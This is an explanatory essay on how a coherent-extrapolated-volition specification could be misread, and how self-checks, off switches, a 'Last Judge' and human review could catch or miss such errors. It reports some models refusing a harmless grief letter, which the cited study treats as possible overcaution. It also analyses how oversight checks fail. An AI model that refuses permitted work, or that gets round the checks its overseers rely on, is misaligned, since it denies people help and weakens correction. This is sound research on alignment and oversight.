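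| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five answers failed for 9.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models showed high disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

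Individual cases showed several kinds of flaw in the specification. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid causing harm. When a risky request has a legitimate research use, they break one of these principles whether they answer or refuse. The requirement for an "objective point of view" did not make clear how to discuss charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. The specification was also too coarse in places. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused and only some suggested safer alternatives, but the evaluators passed all the responses.

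The evaluators also disagreed with one another. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of 5,000 answers and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5%. They agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with about 51% if they had objected at random at those rates. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One evaluator passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues judged that most of these disagreements came from different interpretations rather than carelessness.

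Disagreement is therefore a useful but noisy signal. Total failure was about thirteen times as likely when disagreement was high, but even then at least one answer passed in nine cases out of ten. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into a flaw. The evaluators were also language models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

Some of the disagreement was about how to treat a grieving person. A user who missed their dead father on his birthday asked for a letter in the father's voice, with his favourite sayings and his pet name for the user. Three Claude models declined because this might blur boundaries during grief, while other models treated the request as harmless. Zhang and colleagues took the refusals as a possible sign of excessive caution.

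### Lessons from statutory interpretation

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed methods that courts use to interpret laws. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into rules and had five models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations.

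The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to tell every model how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They tested twelve strategies on the five rules the models had disagreed about most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions, but for some rules only a few strategies reduced it.

The other remedy was to reword the rules. One model judged each case under all twelve strategies, and the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of strategies that produced each verdict. For a yes-or-no question and base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when the verdicts are unanimous, about 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split evenly. Rewording five rules cut their average entropies from a range of 0.265–0.413 to a range of 0.016–0.096.

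But a rewording can produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while its replacement only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a neutral description of a slave market arguably breaks the original rule and satisfies the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's writers intended.

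Both studies are about written rules for chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about an extrapolated specification. An evaluator can compare a chatbot's reply with a rule, but the formula for CEV describes a computation whose result nobody knows in advance. Interpreters could agree on what "knew more" means and still predict different wishes. But competent readers disagreed about OpenAI's specification even though it is long and includes worked examples, so there is little reason to expect more agreement about the single sentence that defines CEV.

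### Terms that lose their referent

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal depends on its model of the world. The agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal has no definite meaning until someone translates it into the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

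De Blanc proposes translating goals by matching the structure of the old and new models. Suppose U assigns a value to each state in the old model, and φ maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over the old states. The value of a new state is then the expected value of U under that distribution. He chooses φ, along with a second map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's observations and the effects of its actions as closely as possible.

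In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. The computed map links the ends to the ends, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position corresponds to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would expect. But if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position would have received a value of about 0.5, and it would be unclear whether standing there met the goal.

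De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it would take too much computation for large models. The search also found several different solutions, and he reported the best from ten attempts.

The meaning of "grief" could also become unclear if the system began with the everyday idea that grief is what people suffer after a death, and later adopted a detailed model of the brain. That model might contain no single thing called grief, only processes such as sleeplessness, searching for the missing person and remembering them with affection. Some of these also occur in happily married people, so treating all of them could make people less fond of one another. The meaning of "refuse" would become uncertain if the system could predict a widow's answer before she heard the question, because her refusal might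 then be either the words she says or the brain state that would lead her to say them.

An observer can check whether a term has lost its referent by paraphrasing the clause with descriptions that used to pick out the same cases. "Treat grief" might become "treat the distress that follows a death" or "treat what people bring to bereavement counsellors". If the system reached the same verdicts with each wording before it changed its model and different verdicts afterwards, the term has probably lost its settled meaning. The observer has to test the paraphrases before the change as well, since rewording may itself alter the meaning. The test would miss a shift that affected every paraphrase equally. For example, if the system stored copies of people's minds and stopped regarding anyone as dead, all three wordings might cover nobody.

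### Readings that defeat the purpose

Yudkowsky describes a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves into a wish. The procedure starts with Fred, changes him and produces a wish, so someone could call it an extrapolation of his volition, though it defeats the purpose of extrapolating. The plant even has some of the improvements that the formula asks for, since it doesn't hate Steve. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object. Evidence against this extreme interpretation has to come from the real Fred or another source outside the procedure.

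In the grief case, the words "treat grief unless the person refuses" would allow the system to erase widows' memories of their husbands so that none of them would grieve. They would also allow it to message each widow at three in the morning on the night of the death and treat her if she had not refused by four.

To catch such readings, an observer needs a statement of purpose written before adoption, so that nobody can adjust the purpose to suit the outcome. Legislatures leave records of their deliberations, but He and colleagues point out that the method for training chatbots on a constitution has no equivalent. Yudkowsky's essay does provide a record for CEV, listing seven motives that include helping people, taking account of moral growth and keeping humankind in charge of its own destiny. The potted plant does not help Fred, and the message at three in the morning leaves the widow with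 little control.

The comparison is less useful for the default treatment, because Yudkowsky's motives include both moral growth and the protection of love. A statement of purpose also needs interpretation. Lawyers still argue about how far courts should rely on legislative records, as He et al. note.

### The same clause applied differently over time

In the first year after adoption, the system might count a shake of the head as a refusal. Twenty years later, it might accept only a form signed before the death. Over the same period, it might extend "grief" from the death of a spouse to the death of a pet, and then to a child leaving home. Each step may look like a reasonable extension of the last, so nobody objects, even though the people who adopted the rule would have rejected the result.

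An observer can detect this drift by keeping a file of settled cases, with the facts as they stood at the time, and having the system decide them again at intervals. If the file held 200 cases and chance changed 2% of verdicts, for example, she should expect about four changes, and twenty would suggest that the interpretation had moved. She should compare new verdicts with the original ones, not with last year's. If drift changes 1% of verdicts each year, a yearly comparison might never raise an alarm, even though as many as a fifth could have changed after twenty years. The file should also be secret, because a system that recognised the old cases could repeat its old answers while applying a new reading everywhere else.

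Keeping the original facts matters because a verdict can change for good reasons. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and the model locked them in. Once it learned that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them confined risked doing more harm than good. Because the facts had changed, the new verdict is not evidence of drift, as a different verdict on the original facts would have been.

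*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that current approaches to AI alignment generally lack robust tools for resolving ambiguity in specifications. Courts limit drift in interpretation by following precedent, but precedent also preserves mistakes, and Yudkowsky's formula deliberately allows the procedure to rewrite itself. A changed verdict may therefore be an improvement. It is more worrying if the system has no record of deciding to change its interpretation, or if the record dates from after the verdicts began to change.

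### A bad text or a bad reader

An odd verdict can come from misreading a sound specification, in which case designers would have to replace the interpreter. It can also come from correctly reading a faulty specification, which they would have to rewrite.

American judges face a similar choice. He and colleagues describe the absurdity doctrine, which lets a court disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. In 1868, the US Supreme Court heard the case of an officer charged with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder. The court held that judges should read laws as containing exceptions for such absurd consequences, so the error lay in the literal reading. In 1924, the court applied an immigration law as written, even though it favoured the wives of naturalized citizens over those of citizens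 born in the country, and left any correction to Congress.

Hart's distinction between clear and doubtful cases helps to locate the fault. If a widow says "No, never" and one interpreter counts this as consent, the case is clear and the interpreter is at fault. If every interpreter agrees that a widow in a coma has not refused, and so the system treats her, the text is at fault, because its authors assumed that everyone could answer. "Not now" is a doubtful case, and if interpreters disagree about it, this shows only that the text's authors left a question open. On the constitutive reading, that case has no right output until someone defines the term. On the evidential reading, one interpretation may still lead closer to the right answer, but the text doesn't show which.

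Agreement among interpreters does not always show whether the fault lies in the specification or in their reading of it. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues traced this to a conflict in the specification between factual accuracy and presenting any point of view. But five models from one company may also share a misreading learned in training.

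It can also be hard to say which cases are clear. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park by imagining veterans who want to put a wartime truck there as a memorial. The truck fits the dictionary definition of a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule was probably not trying to keep out memorials. People recognise this because they share a background that an AI system may lack.

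The absurdity doctrine depends on what people find absurd, so it has the same weakness as any confident moral judgment. Arbital's Greeks would have used it to restore glorious deaths in combat. Designers could reduce this risk by allowing the doctrine only against results that conflict with the recorded purpose. If the Greeks' recorded purpose had been to learn what wiser people would choose, they would have had grounds to reject a world of paperclips but not a peaceful one. But if it had included glorious death, the doctrine would still have led them to reject the better future.

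## Whether the extrapolation can detect its own errors

The Greeks who included glorious death in their statement of purpose could judge the future only by Greek standards. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would supply better judges, people who knew more than the designers and had thought for longer. These people should find mistakes that the designers missed, and the system could compute their verdict without asking anyone alive.

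### The implicit escape hatch

Yudkowsky complained that other proposals for AI morality laid down a few great principles and left no way out if the principles were wrong. He did not add an escape clause to his own proposal because he thought extrapolation already contained one. The system would work out what people would want, including what they would want done about the extrapolation itself. If they would not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself with something they would want, or shut down in an orderly way. For example, if it predicted that people wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, it would stop, even though nobody had written any code for that objection. It would also use its greater intelligence to search for errors, unforeseen consequences and "future horrors".

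The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" adds the condition that the procedure must be one people would want used on them. The system applies this condition early by checking whether Fred wants his hatred of Steve to count before determining what he wants overall.

Yudkowsky's preference for extrapolating humanity together rests partly on the same idea. A system that gave each person their own extrapolated wish would need fixed rules for how individuals affect one another. Nobody's individual wish could change those rules, so any mistake in them "would be enshrined forever". Humanity's joint wish could replace a collective procedure with an individual one, but the reverse change would be impossible.

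If the hatch works, the programmers don't have to get the procedure right the first time. But the first version must still be well defined and answer very hard questions well, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Yudkowsky also warns that improved wishes can't lift the extrapolation from above "like a skyhook." It has to start from people as they are, so a fault at the start affects the process that produces the improved judges.

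Two faults in the grief case show the difference this makes. Suppose the data on mourners came mostly from clinics. Extrapolated widows who knew everything the system knows would see that this was a poor sample and ask for a better one. Suppose instead that the system interpreted "knew more" as knowing the medical facts about grief. The extrapolated widows would be experts on sleep and blood pressure but would not know that anything was missing. They would approve of the default treatment and of the procedure that recommended it.

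Self-revision can also make an error permanent. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80% of people turn out selfish even after extrapolation and vote to rewrite the procedure so that it ignores the other 20%. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to prohibit it in advance, because he thinks tampering would add other errors.

### A vote by the contributors

Arbital describes a computed check for this kind of case, in which most people, correctly extrapolated, would want something monstrous. The check asks what the people who contributed to the project would think of everyone's CEV:

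1. The system extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody would check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about being checked, the system deletes the worry and extrapolates them without it.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by their contribution, and computes whether they would accept the first result. They can answer yes or no but can't ask for changes.
3. If they would accept it, the system acts on it.
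4. If not, the system extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback version in the same way, and the system acts on it if they accept.
6. If they reject the fallback too, the system shuts down safely and the designers think again.

The first step includes the deletion because extrapolated people who foresaw a veto might ask for something else to avoid it. The contributors would then be shaping the future without rejecting anything. Arbital refers here to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that works best overall, including its effects on anyone who predicts that policy.

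The system also removes strategic thoughts from the contributors, who might otherwise reject an acceptable first result because they expected to like the fallback better. In Arbital's proposal, they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, whatever would replace it. The page argues that the people left out of the fallback can't coherently complain, because if it is all right to act without regard for others, it is all right to exclude them.

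The contributors' vote can expose a bad choice of population, because it and everyone's CEV include different people's wishes. But it can miss faults in the extrapolation itself, because the same procedure extrapolates both groups, with the same model of minds and the same interpretation of "knew more". Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone's CEV has a 10% chance of being terrible, made up of 6% from whose wishes it includes and 4% from a fault in how it extrapolates anybody. Suppose the contributors would catch nine in ten cases of the first kind and none of the second, and would never reject a good result. If they approve the result, the chance that it is terrible falls from 10% to about 4.9% (0.046 out of 0.946), and 87% of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

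The deletion rule could also remove moral objections. An extrapolated person might object that a few builders should have no veto over everybody else. The system could easily delete this objection because it is also a worry about being checked. The escape hatch would then fail on this subject, because it depends on the wish that was deleted.

### An off switch for an extrapolated person

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would be an ordinary living person. In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, Cederborg examines a variant in which an extrapolated person holds the off switch. Such a judge should understand the design far better than anyone alive.

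The switch might have a bug, or reckless people who were sure of their target might remove it. Careful people might also disable it after it had stopped several launches, because they reasonably but wrongly thought it was broken and a rival was about to launch something worse.

Cederborg's main argument assumes that the switch works as designed. The designers choose Steve as the judge, but their procedure relies on a false assumption about what kind of thing a human mind is. As a result, it extrapolates something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. This thing becomes intelligent enough to understand everything that has happened, including the mix-up. Knowing that it did not come from a human makes it very uncomfortable about interfering with anything that humans have started. The target troubles it too, but its reluctance to interfere is stronger, so it approves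 the launch.

Steve would not have had this scruple, but giving him a second switch wouldn't help, because he wouldn't have joined the project if he had understood what was wrong with the target. The extrapolated agent also doesn't treat the false assumption as a reason to stop. It knows that any procedure designed by ordinary people will contain some misunderstanding, so it isn't surprised to find one.

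The thing's extreme deference to humans is strange, and Cederborg gives no reason to think it likely. Most minds resembling Steve's would presumably still object to a future full of torture. But his argument only requires that such deference be possible, since he is arguing against relying on the switch, not against having one. The general problem doesn't depend on deference. If the same false assumption about minds is built into both the target and the judge, it can distort both the future and the judgment meant to catch the distortion, much as separately written programs can fail on the same input.

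### Why the system would see no mistake

Cederborg accepts that a highly intelligent system that had extrapolated the wrong thing would know exactly what had happened. It would still have no reason to see a problem, because the definitions that produced the result also define its goal. If its parliament handed power to a few fanatics, the system would understand how this came about and would try to give the fanatics what they had won.

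He adds a second group of fanatics to show how much can depend on a detail. Under one of their holy laws, any world negotiated with heretics is an abomination. Under another, they must do everything they can to raise their children in the right religion, which in the parliament requires negotiating. If the extrapolation resolves this conflict in favour of negotiation, the second group's religion rules the universe; otherwise the first group's does. Either way, the system would be pursuing its goal correctly, and nothing in that goal would identify the other result as the true one.

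Cederborg concludes that relying on an AI to notice a "wrong" extrapolation is the same as relying on it to notice that it has the wrong goal. This is true of errors in the definition, but a system can still discover that it has failed to carry the definition out. If it aims at Yudkowsky's idealized extrapolation rather than whatever its own program outputs, it has reason to correct a false belief about mourners or a program that skips part of the population.

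A design can also change which errors fall into each of the two kinds. If the AI first learned what its makers mean, as Arbital tentatively suggested, it would have a reason to treat the substitute as a mistake, since the makers meant to extrapolate Steve. But what it learned about their meaning would then define its goal, and it would have no reason to doubt that understanding except any that came from the understanding itself.

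### Requiring the result to approve of the procedure

Cederborg argues that an apparent safeguard, the condition that people must want the procedure used on them, can act as a filter. He imagines Dave, a possible result of an extrapolation, who approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if it produces Dave. Requiring the result to approve of the procedure strongly favours minds like Dave's.

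Suppose that every reasonable way of extrapolating Steve leads to someone who rejects any procedure that favours minds like Dave's. The requirement rules out all of those people. The remaining candidate may be Dave, who then represents Steve because Steve's better-informed selves would have rejected that choice, or a version of Steve who doesn't understand extrapolation well enough to see the problem. No one objects, because the living Steve doesn't understand the problem, Dave is happy with the result, and the system is pursuing its goal.

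The filter is most harmful when the judge and the target share a flaw. An extrapolated judge who understood the flaw might reject the target and press the switch, but he would also reject the procedure that produced him, so the requirement would already have excluded him. Extrapolating further until the judge sees the flaw is not a sure remedy, because it might produce someone the original person could not understand. That is a legitimate reason to stop earlier, so a short extrapolation would not seem suspicious.

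How much damage the requirement does depends on what happens after a rejection. If the procedure runs once and a rejection stops the system, approval is an ordinary test. If the system keeps looking until it finds a mind that approves, the requirement selects for approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the procedure has a 10% chance of being flawed, that a flawed procedure produces an approving mind in 10% of attempts, that a sound procedure does so in 80%, and that attempts are independent.

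| Attempts allowed | Flawed procedure gets approval | Sound procedure gets approval | Chance of a flaw after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Up to three | 27% | 99% | 2.9% |
| Until something approves | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An observer learns nothing from approval in the bottom row. Cederborg's Dave belongs there because the definition includes a requirement that only approving minds can meet. Yudkowsky seems to have seen part of the danger. He would allow programmers about three tries at a starting definition, and thought that anyone who needed more was incompetent.

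### Several copies of the same newspaper

Wittgenstein's private language argument in *Philosophical Investigations* concludes that a language only its user could ever understand would be unintelligible to that user too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*. As part of the argument, he imagines someone who tests a memory by consulting a table that exists only in his imagination. This check is empty because "justification consists in appealing to something independent", as quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein compares it to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

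The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a more detailed case in 2000. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes on that basis that the tank is full, notices that the reading matches her belief, and counts one correct reading. The next day it reads a quarter, and she does the same. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is bad reasoning even if the gauge is accurate, because Roxanne would have recorded a perfect score for a broken one.

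Stewart Cohen argued that any theory of knowledge faces this difficulty if it lets people learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. In one of his examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it isn't a white table under red light. Something must be wrong with ruling out red lighting so easily. A stricter principle would let people learn from a source only once they knew it was reliable, but then it is hard to see how anyone could learn that their first source is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* looks for a reply, based on work by Martin Davies, that doesn't rely on this principle.

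Asking extrapolated people whether the extrapolation works well is similar to Roxanne checking her gauge against its own readings, because the extrapolation being tested produces their answers. Unlike her method, which could never have recorded a mismatch, this test can fail, because the extrapolated people can say no. The strength of their approval as evidence depends on the fault being tested for. Suppose the fault is relying on clinic data. If a sound procedure would win approval 95% of the time and one with this fault only 30%, approval is good evidence against the fault. But if a procedure that interpreted "knew more" too narrowly would also win approval 95% of the time, approval is no evidence against the narrow interpretation.

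### What a self-check can catch

A second copy of the newspaper can reveal that a smudge changed a 3 into an 8 in the first copy, but not that the reporter invented the story. Similarly, Roxanne could tell from the gauge alone that something was wrong if it showed "full" and then "empty" while the car was parked in the garage.

An extrapolation can find its own inconsistencies, such as recommending default treatment for widows but not for widowers in identical circumstances. It can find mistakes in execution by repeating a calculation or checking that it included everyone it was meant to include. It can also find errors that it already has the means to recognize, such as a false estimate of how many mourners recover within a year when better records are available.

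Yudkowsky suggests one way the system could check itself for incoherence. It would try to extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without more distant wishes vetoing them. If that failed, it would try a different order of evaluation. If that also failed, it would conclude that humanity didn't want anything in the relevant sense. He allows only this small search and says the system must not force an answer.

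Cederborg accepts that an extrapolated off switch could stop failed implementations and might sometimes stop a bad target. He compares it to a seat belt, which is worth wearing but dangerous for a driver who thinks it protects him from everything. He also warns that, just as good brakes can let a driver reach a place where something worse than a crash happens to him, an off switch that prevents failed implementations could help designers implement a terrible target.

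A checker that catches botched launches also makes it more likely that a terrible target is hit. Suppose that the target has a 10% chance of being terrible and that half of all launches are botched, with the same result as not launching. Let a good outcome be worth 1, no launch 0 and hitting a terrible target −h. Without a checker, a launch is worth 0.45 − 0.05h on average. If a checker catches every botched launch and the designers try again until they succeed, the value doubles to 0.9 − 0.1h. Doubling helps if h is less than 9. If h is more than 9, it makes things worse, but launching was already worse than doing nothing. In this simple model, the checker is worth having whenever the launch is worth attempting, but it can't make up for a target that is too likely to be terrible. The case for the checker would be stronger if a botched launch were itself a catastrophe.

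Somebody has to measure how good the checker is before it can be trusted. Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He would want to confirm that the AI was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether an AI works sensibly. The programmers could test this by planting known faults in copies of the procedure and counting how many the AI found. The count would show how well it finds the kinds of fault that programmers can think of.

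### Language models correcting their own answers

Research on how well language models correct their own mistakes fits the distinction between errors that a system has the means to recognize and those it doesn't. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers without tools, answer keys or human feedback. Some of the questions were satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check, and reconsidering removed about 66% of the errors on average.

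The results for one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, show how the benefit shrank on other tasks.

| Task | Correct at first | Correct after reconsidering | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
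| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

*All figures are percentages of all questions in the set.*

On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, the model changed many answers and did slightly worse overall. In a clue-giving word game, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored lower. Across the reasoning tasks, gains were larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Models gained little or nothing on tasks such as recommending films, which were neither easy to check nor demanding to reason about. Language models rated how checkable each task was, so the correlation is only indicative. Still, working out what a widow would want after fifty years of reflection seems closer to recommending a film than to solving a satisfiability problem, since there is no list of conditions to check the answer against.

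Part of the difficulty is that models treat their own claims differently from other people's. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to audit its work. In other versions, they repeated the claim character for character but attributed it to the user, a calculator or a stored memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these sources led the model to explicitly reject the claim more often, by a statistically significant margin. The most effective source in each of those 10 raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. In logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B rejected 93% of false claims when they appeared to come from the user but none when they appeared as its own thoughts.

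Some of this gain came from drawing attention to the claim, because the baseline version didn't repeat it. For one model, the researchers separated the effects and found that marking the claim off from the surrounding text explained part of the increase and the label explained the rest. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the planted mistake, so the labels exposed errors more than they improved answers. This suggests that showing the system its own intermediate conclusions as though somebody else had written them would be an easy way to improve an extrapolation. It would help only with errors that the system can recognize once it looks at them. It also carries a risk, because a single instruction to trust the outside claim without checking it removed the models' resistance to adopting false claims.

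Labels can't be the whole explanation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh conversation and without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for some judges being more lenient and some mistakes being more convincing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a related pattern for 21 models. Models that were good at solving problems tended to accept more wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. Presumably, whatever led a model to make a mistake also led it to accept that mistake when checking.

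An error reported by a self-check deserves more confidence than a clean result. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They checked their work in more than 99% of cases, and when a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. Many errors still got through, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested a lightweight program that looks for inconsistencies in a model's reasoning as the model produces it. The program flagged 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. According to the paper, such local checks can't establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises. An extrapolation of something other than Steve would fail on both counts and could still be consistent at every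 step.

Other results are more encouraging. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training even small models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that they could then judge another model's solutions too. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can help even when it is the same model that did the work, because it can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim at a time, and look up evidence that the first attempt overlooked. It can still miss errors in claims that no one examines or that the evidence can't settle. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains both with and without outside sources, but steadier ones with them. These are reasons to build self-checks into an extrapolation. For questions of fact, such as how long mourners take to recover, a system could train its checker on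 known answers and have it look things up, but it has no known answers or reference sources for checking the settings and the meaning of the terms.

More capable systems won't necessarily be better at finding their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix. This explanation is a guess based on very few models, and Stav and colleagues offer a different one for their strongest model's small gains, that it had less left to correct. If the guess is right, improving an extrapolation would remove the errors a self-check finds most easily and leave the ones it tends to miss.

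The study closest to the subject of extrapolation, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that when models revise their moral answers over several rounds, their performance converges. The instruction to revise activates certain concepts in the model, and as these stabilize, the model becomes less uncertain. Yudkowsky's procedure for defining wisdom also repeats a question until the answers stop changing. Because the models' stability depends on which concepts the instruction activates, it is weak evidence that the final answer is right. If a system repeatedly asked itself whether treating grief by default was good for widows' health, it might soon settle on a confident yes without considering what other purposes mourning served.

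## Checks by people outside the extrapolation

Living people know less than the extrapolated judges, but their opinions don't come from the extrapolation procedure, so they could catch errors the judges miss. For example, almost anyone who has mourned a husband would notice that a question about widows' health leaves out most of what mourning is for, even if the judges did not. Living people could review a forecast of what the system would do and stop it before launch, or watch what it does afterwards.

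### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would act before launch. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, show them the extrapolated outcome, and get back one bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. He didn't commit to the idea. He thought a better theory of safe AI would settle whether the check was necessary, and he warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely.

Yudkowsky still relied on the Last Judge when a correspondent, Christian Rovner, objected that nothing in CEV stopped a majority from disenfranchising a minority. He refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He replied that CEV could in theory do awful things, but the Last Judge would have to approve them first. He also wanted a judge to review the answer if the system tried more than one definition of what people want in search of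 a coherent result.

Yudkowsky distinguishes adjusting a CEV from stopping it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He argues that programmers who adjust a running CEV until it produces what they like are taking over the world. They may refuse to go ahead, though, because nobody has to take part in something they object to. They can therefore destroy the AI, vote on whether to destroy it, or leave that decision to a judge. Yudkowsky says that destroying it would leave humanity no worse off than before. His own essay gives a reason to doubt this, since it warns that careless researchers may build something lethal first, and the time spent on an abandoned project would have given them longer to do so.

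The permission to stop also ends once someone makes the final decision, and from then on the programmers have no special role. The Last Judge can therefore catch only errors that are visible in a forecast.

Stopping the system requires less knowledge than correcting it. A judge who sees a future in which nobody mourns may be right that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the error is in the clinic data or in the interpretation of "knew more". To correct the system, she would have to know which.

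### Ratification

Bostrom described a more elaborate preview, which he called ratification, in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Before launching a system meant to carry out humanity's CEV, its builders would make a second AI, an oracle, used only to predict what the first would do. The oracle could show pictures of the future, give statistics on how many people would exist and how well they would live, and describe the lives of people picked at random. It could also point out things the reviewers hadn't thought to ask about. If the forecast showed a ruined world, the builders would scrap the code. Bostrom assumed for the example that they had already built the oracle safely, which is a large assumption.

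Bostrom thought that previewing CEV's verdict also had costs. Rival groups can agree on CEV partly because none of them knows the verdict and each expects to be vindicated, and a forecast would remove that basis for agreement. Sponsors who saw what the future would demand of them might lose their resolve. He still favoured a preview, but suggested giving the reviewer only a veto that she could use a few times, with no power to adjust the details.

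Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thought these costs were far too small to matter. She argued that anyone who believes a machine has a substantial chance of destroying the world should not give up an effective way of checking it because sponsors might demand a larger share. She added that if the builders wanted some uncertainty about who would benefit, they could restore it with deliberate randomness.

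### Review after adoption

The oracle's forecast may leave things out, so people might keep reviewing the system once it is acting. They could inspect samples of its decisions, hear complaints from widows, and decide every ten years whether to continue. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines a similar arrangement for a superintelligent AI with limited public authority. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve it, and would have to reauthorize it at intervals.

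Rost compares this with how legislators oversee a central bank whose staff know more about money than they do. Anyone can see whether inflation met the target, the bank has to explain itself to a legislature whose economists can follow the explanation, and politicians can replace the bank's leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that with an AI that far surpasses its overseers, all three weaken together, because each needs overseers who can judge the results. The AI may also be able to foresee and influence the measures its overseers use.

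Part of his conceptual argument is true by definition, because he counts the gap in ability as radical once overseers can no longer judge independently. This leaves open which decisions they can't judge. A widow can tell that she refused the treatment and received it anyway, however intelligent the system is, but she can't tell whether a thousand small changes in her town made people less inclined to mourn.

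Simple rules would let people check more of the system's decisions. Yudkowsky imagined a good world run by CEV as having a small set of background rules, like laws of nature, that people could learn in a reasonable time and use to predict what would happen. People could check whether the system followed a rule such as "nobody who has refused receives treatment" without understanding the system. But he left this feature out of the starting procedure because it was a guess and might be hard to remove later, so reviewers could not count on having it.

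He also expected CEV to turn gradually into direct voting. People's present decisions carry some weight in the extrapolation, and once people are knowledgeable and wise enough, their votes could decide the outcome. Until then, a forecast that they would later be horrified by the result can override their vote. The public's actual opinion would therefore count least in the early years, when there had been the least time to discover a bad starting definition.

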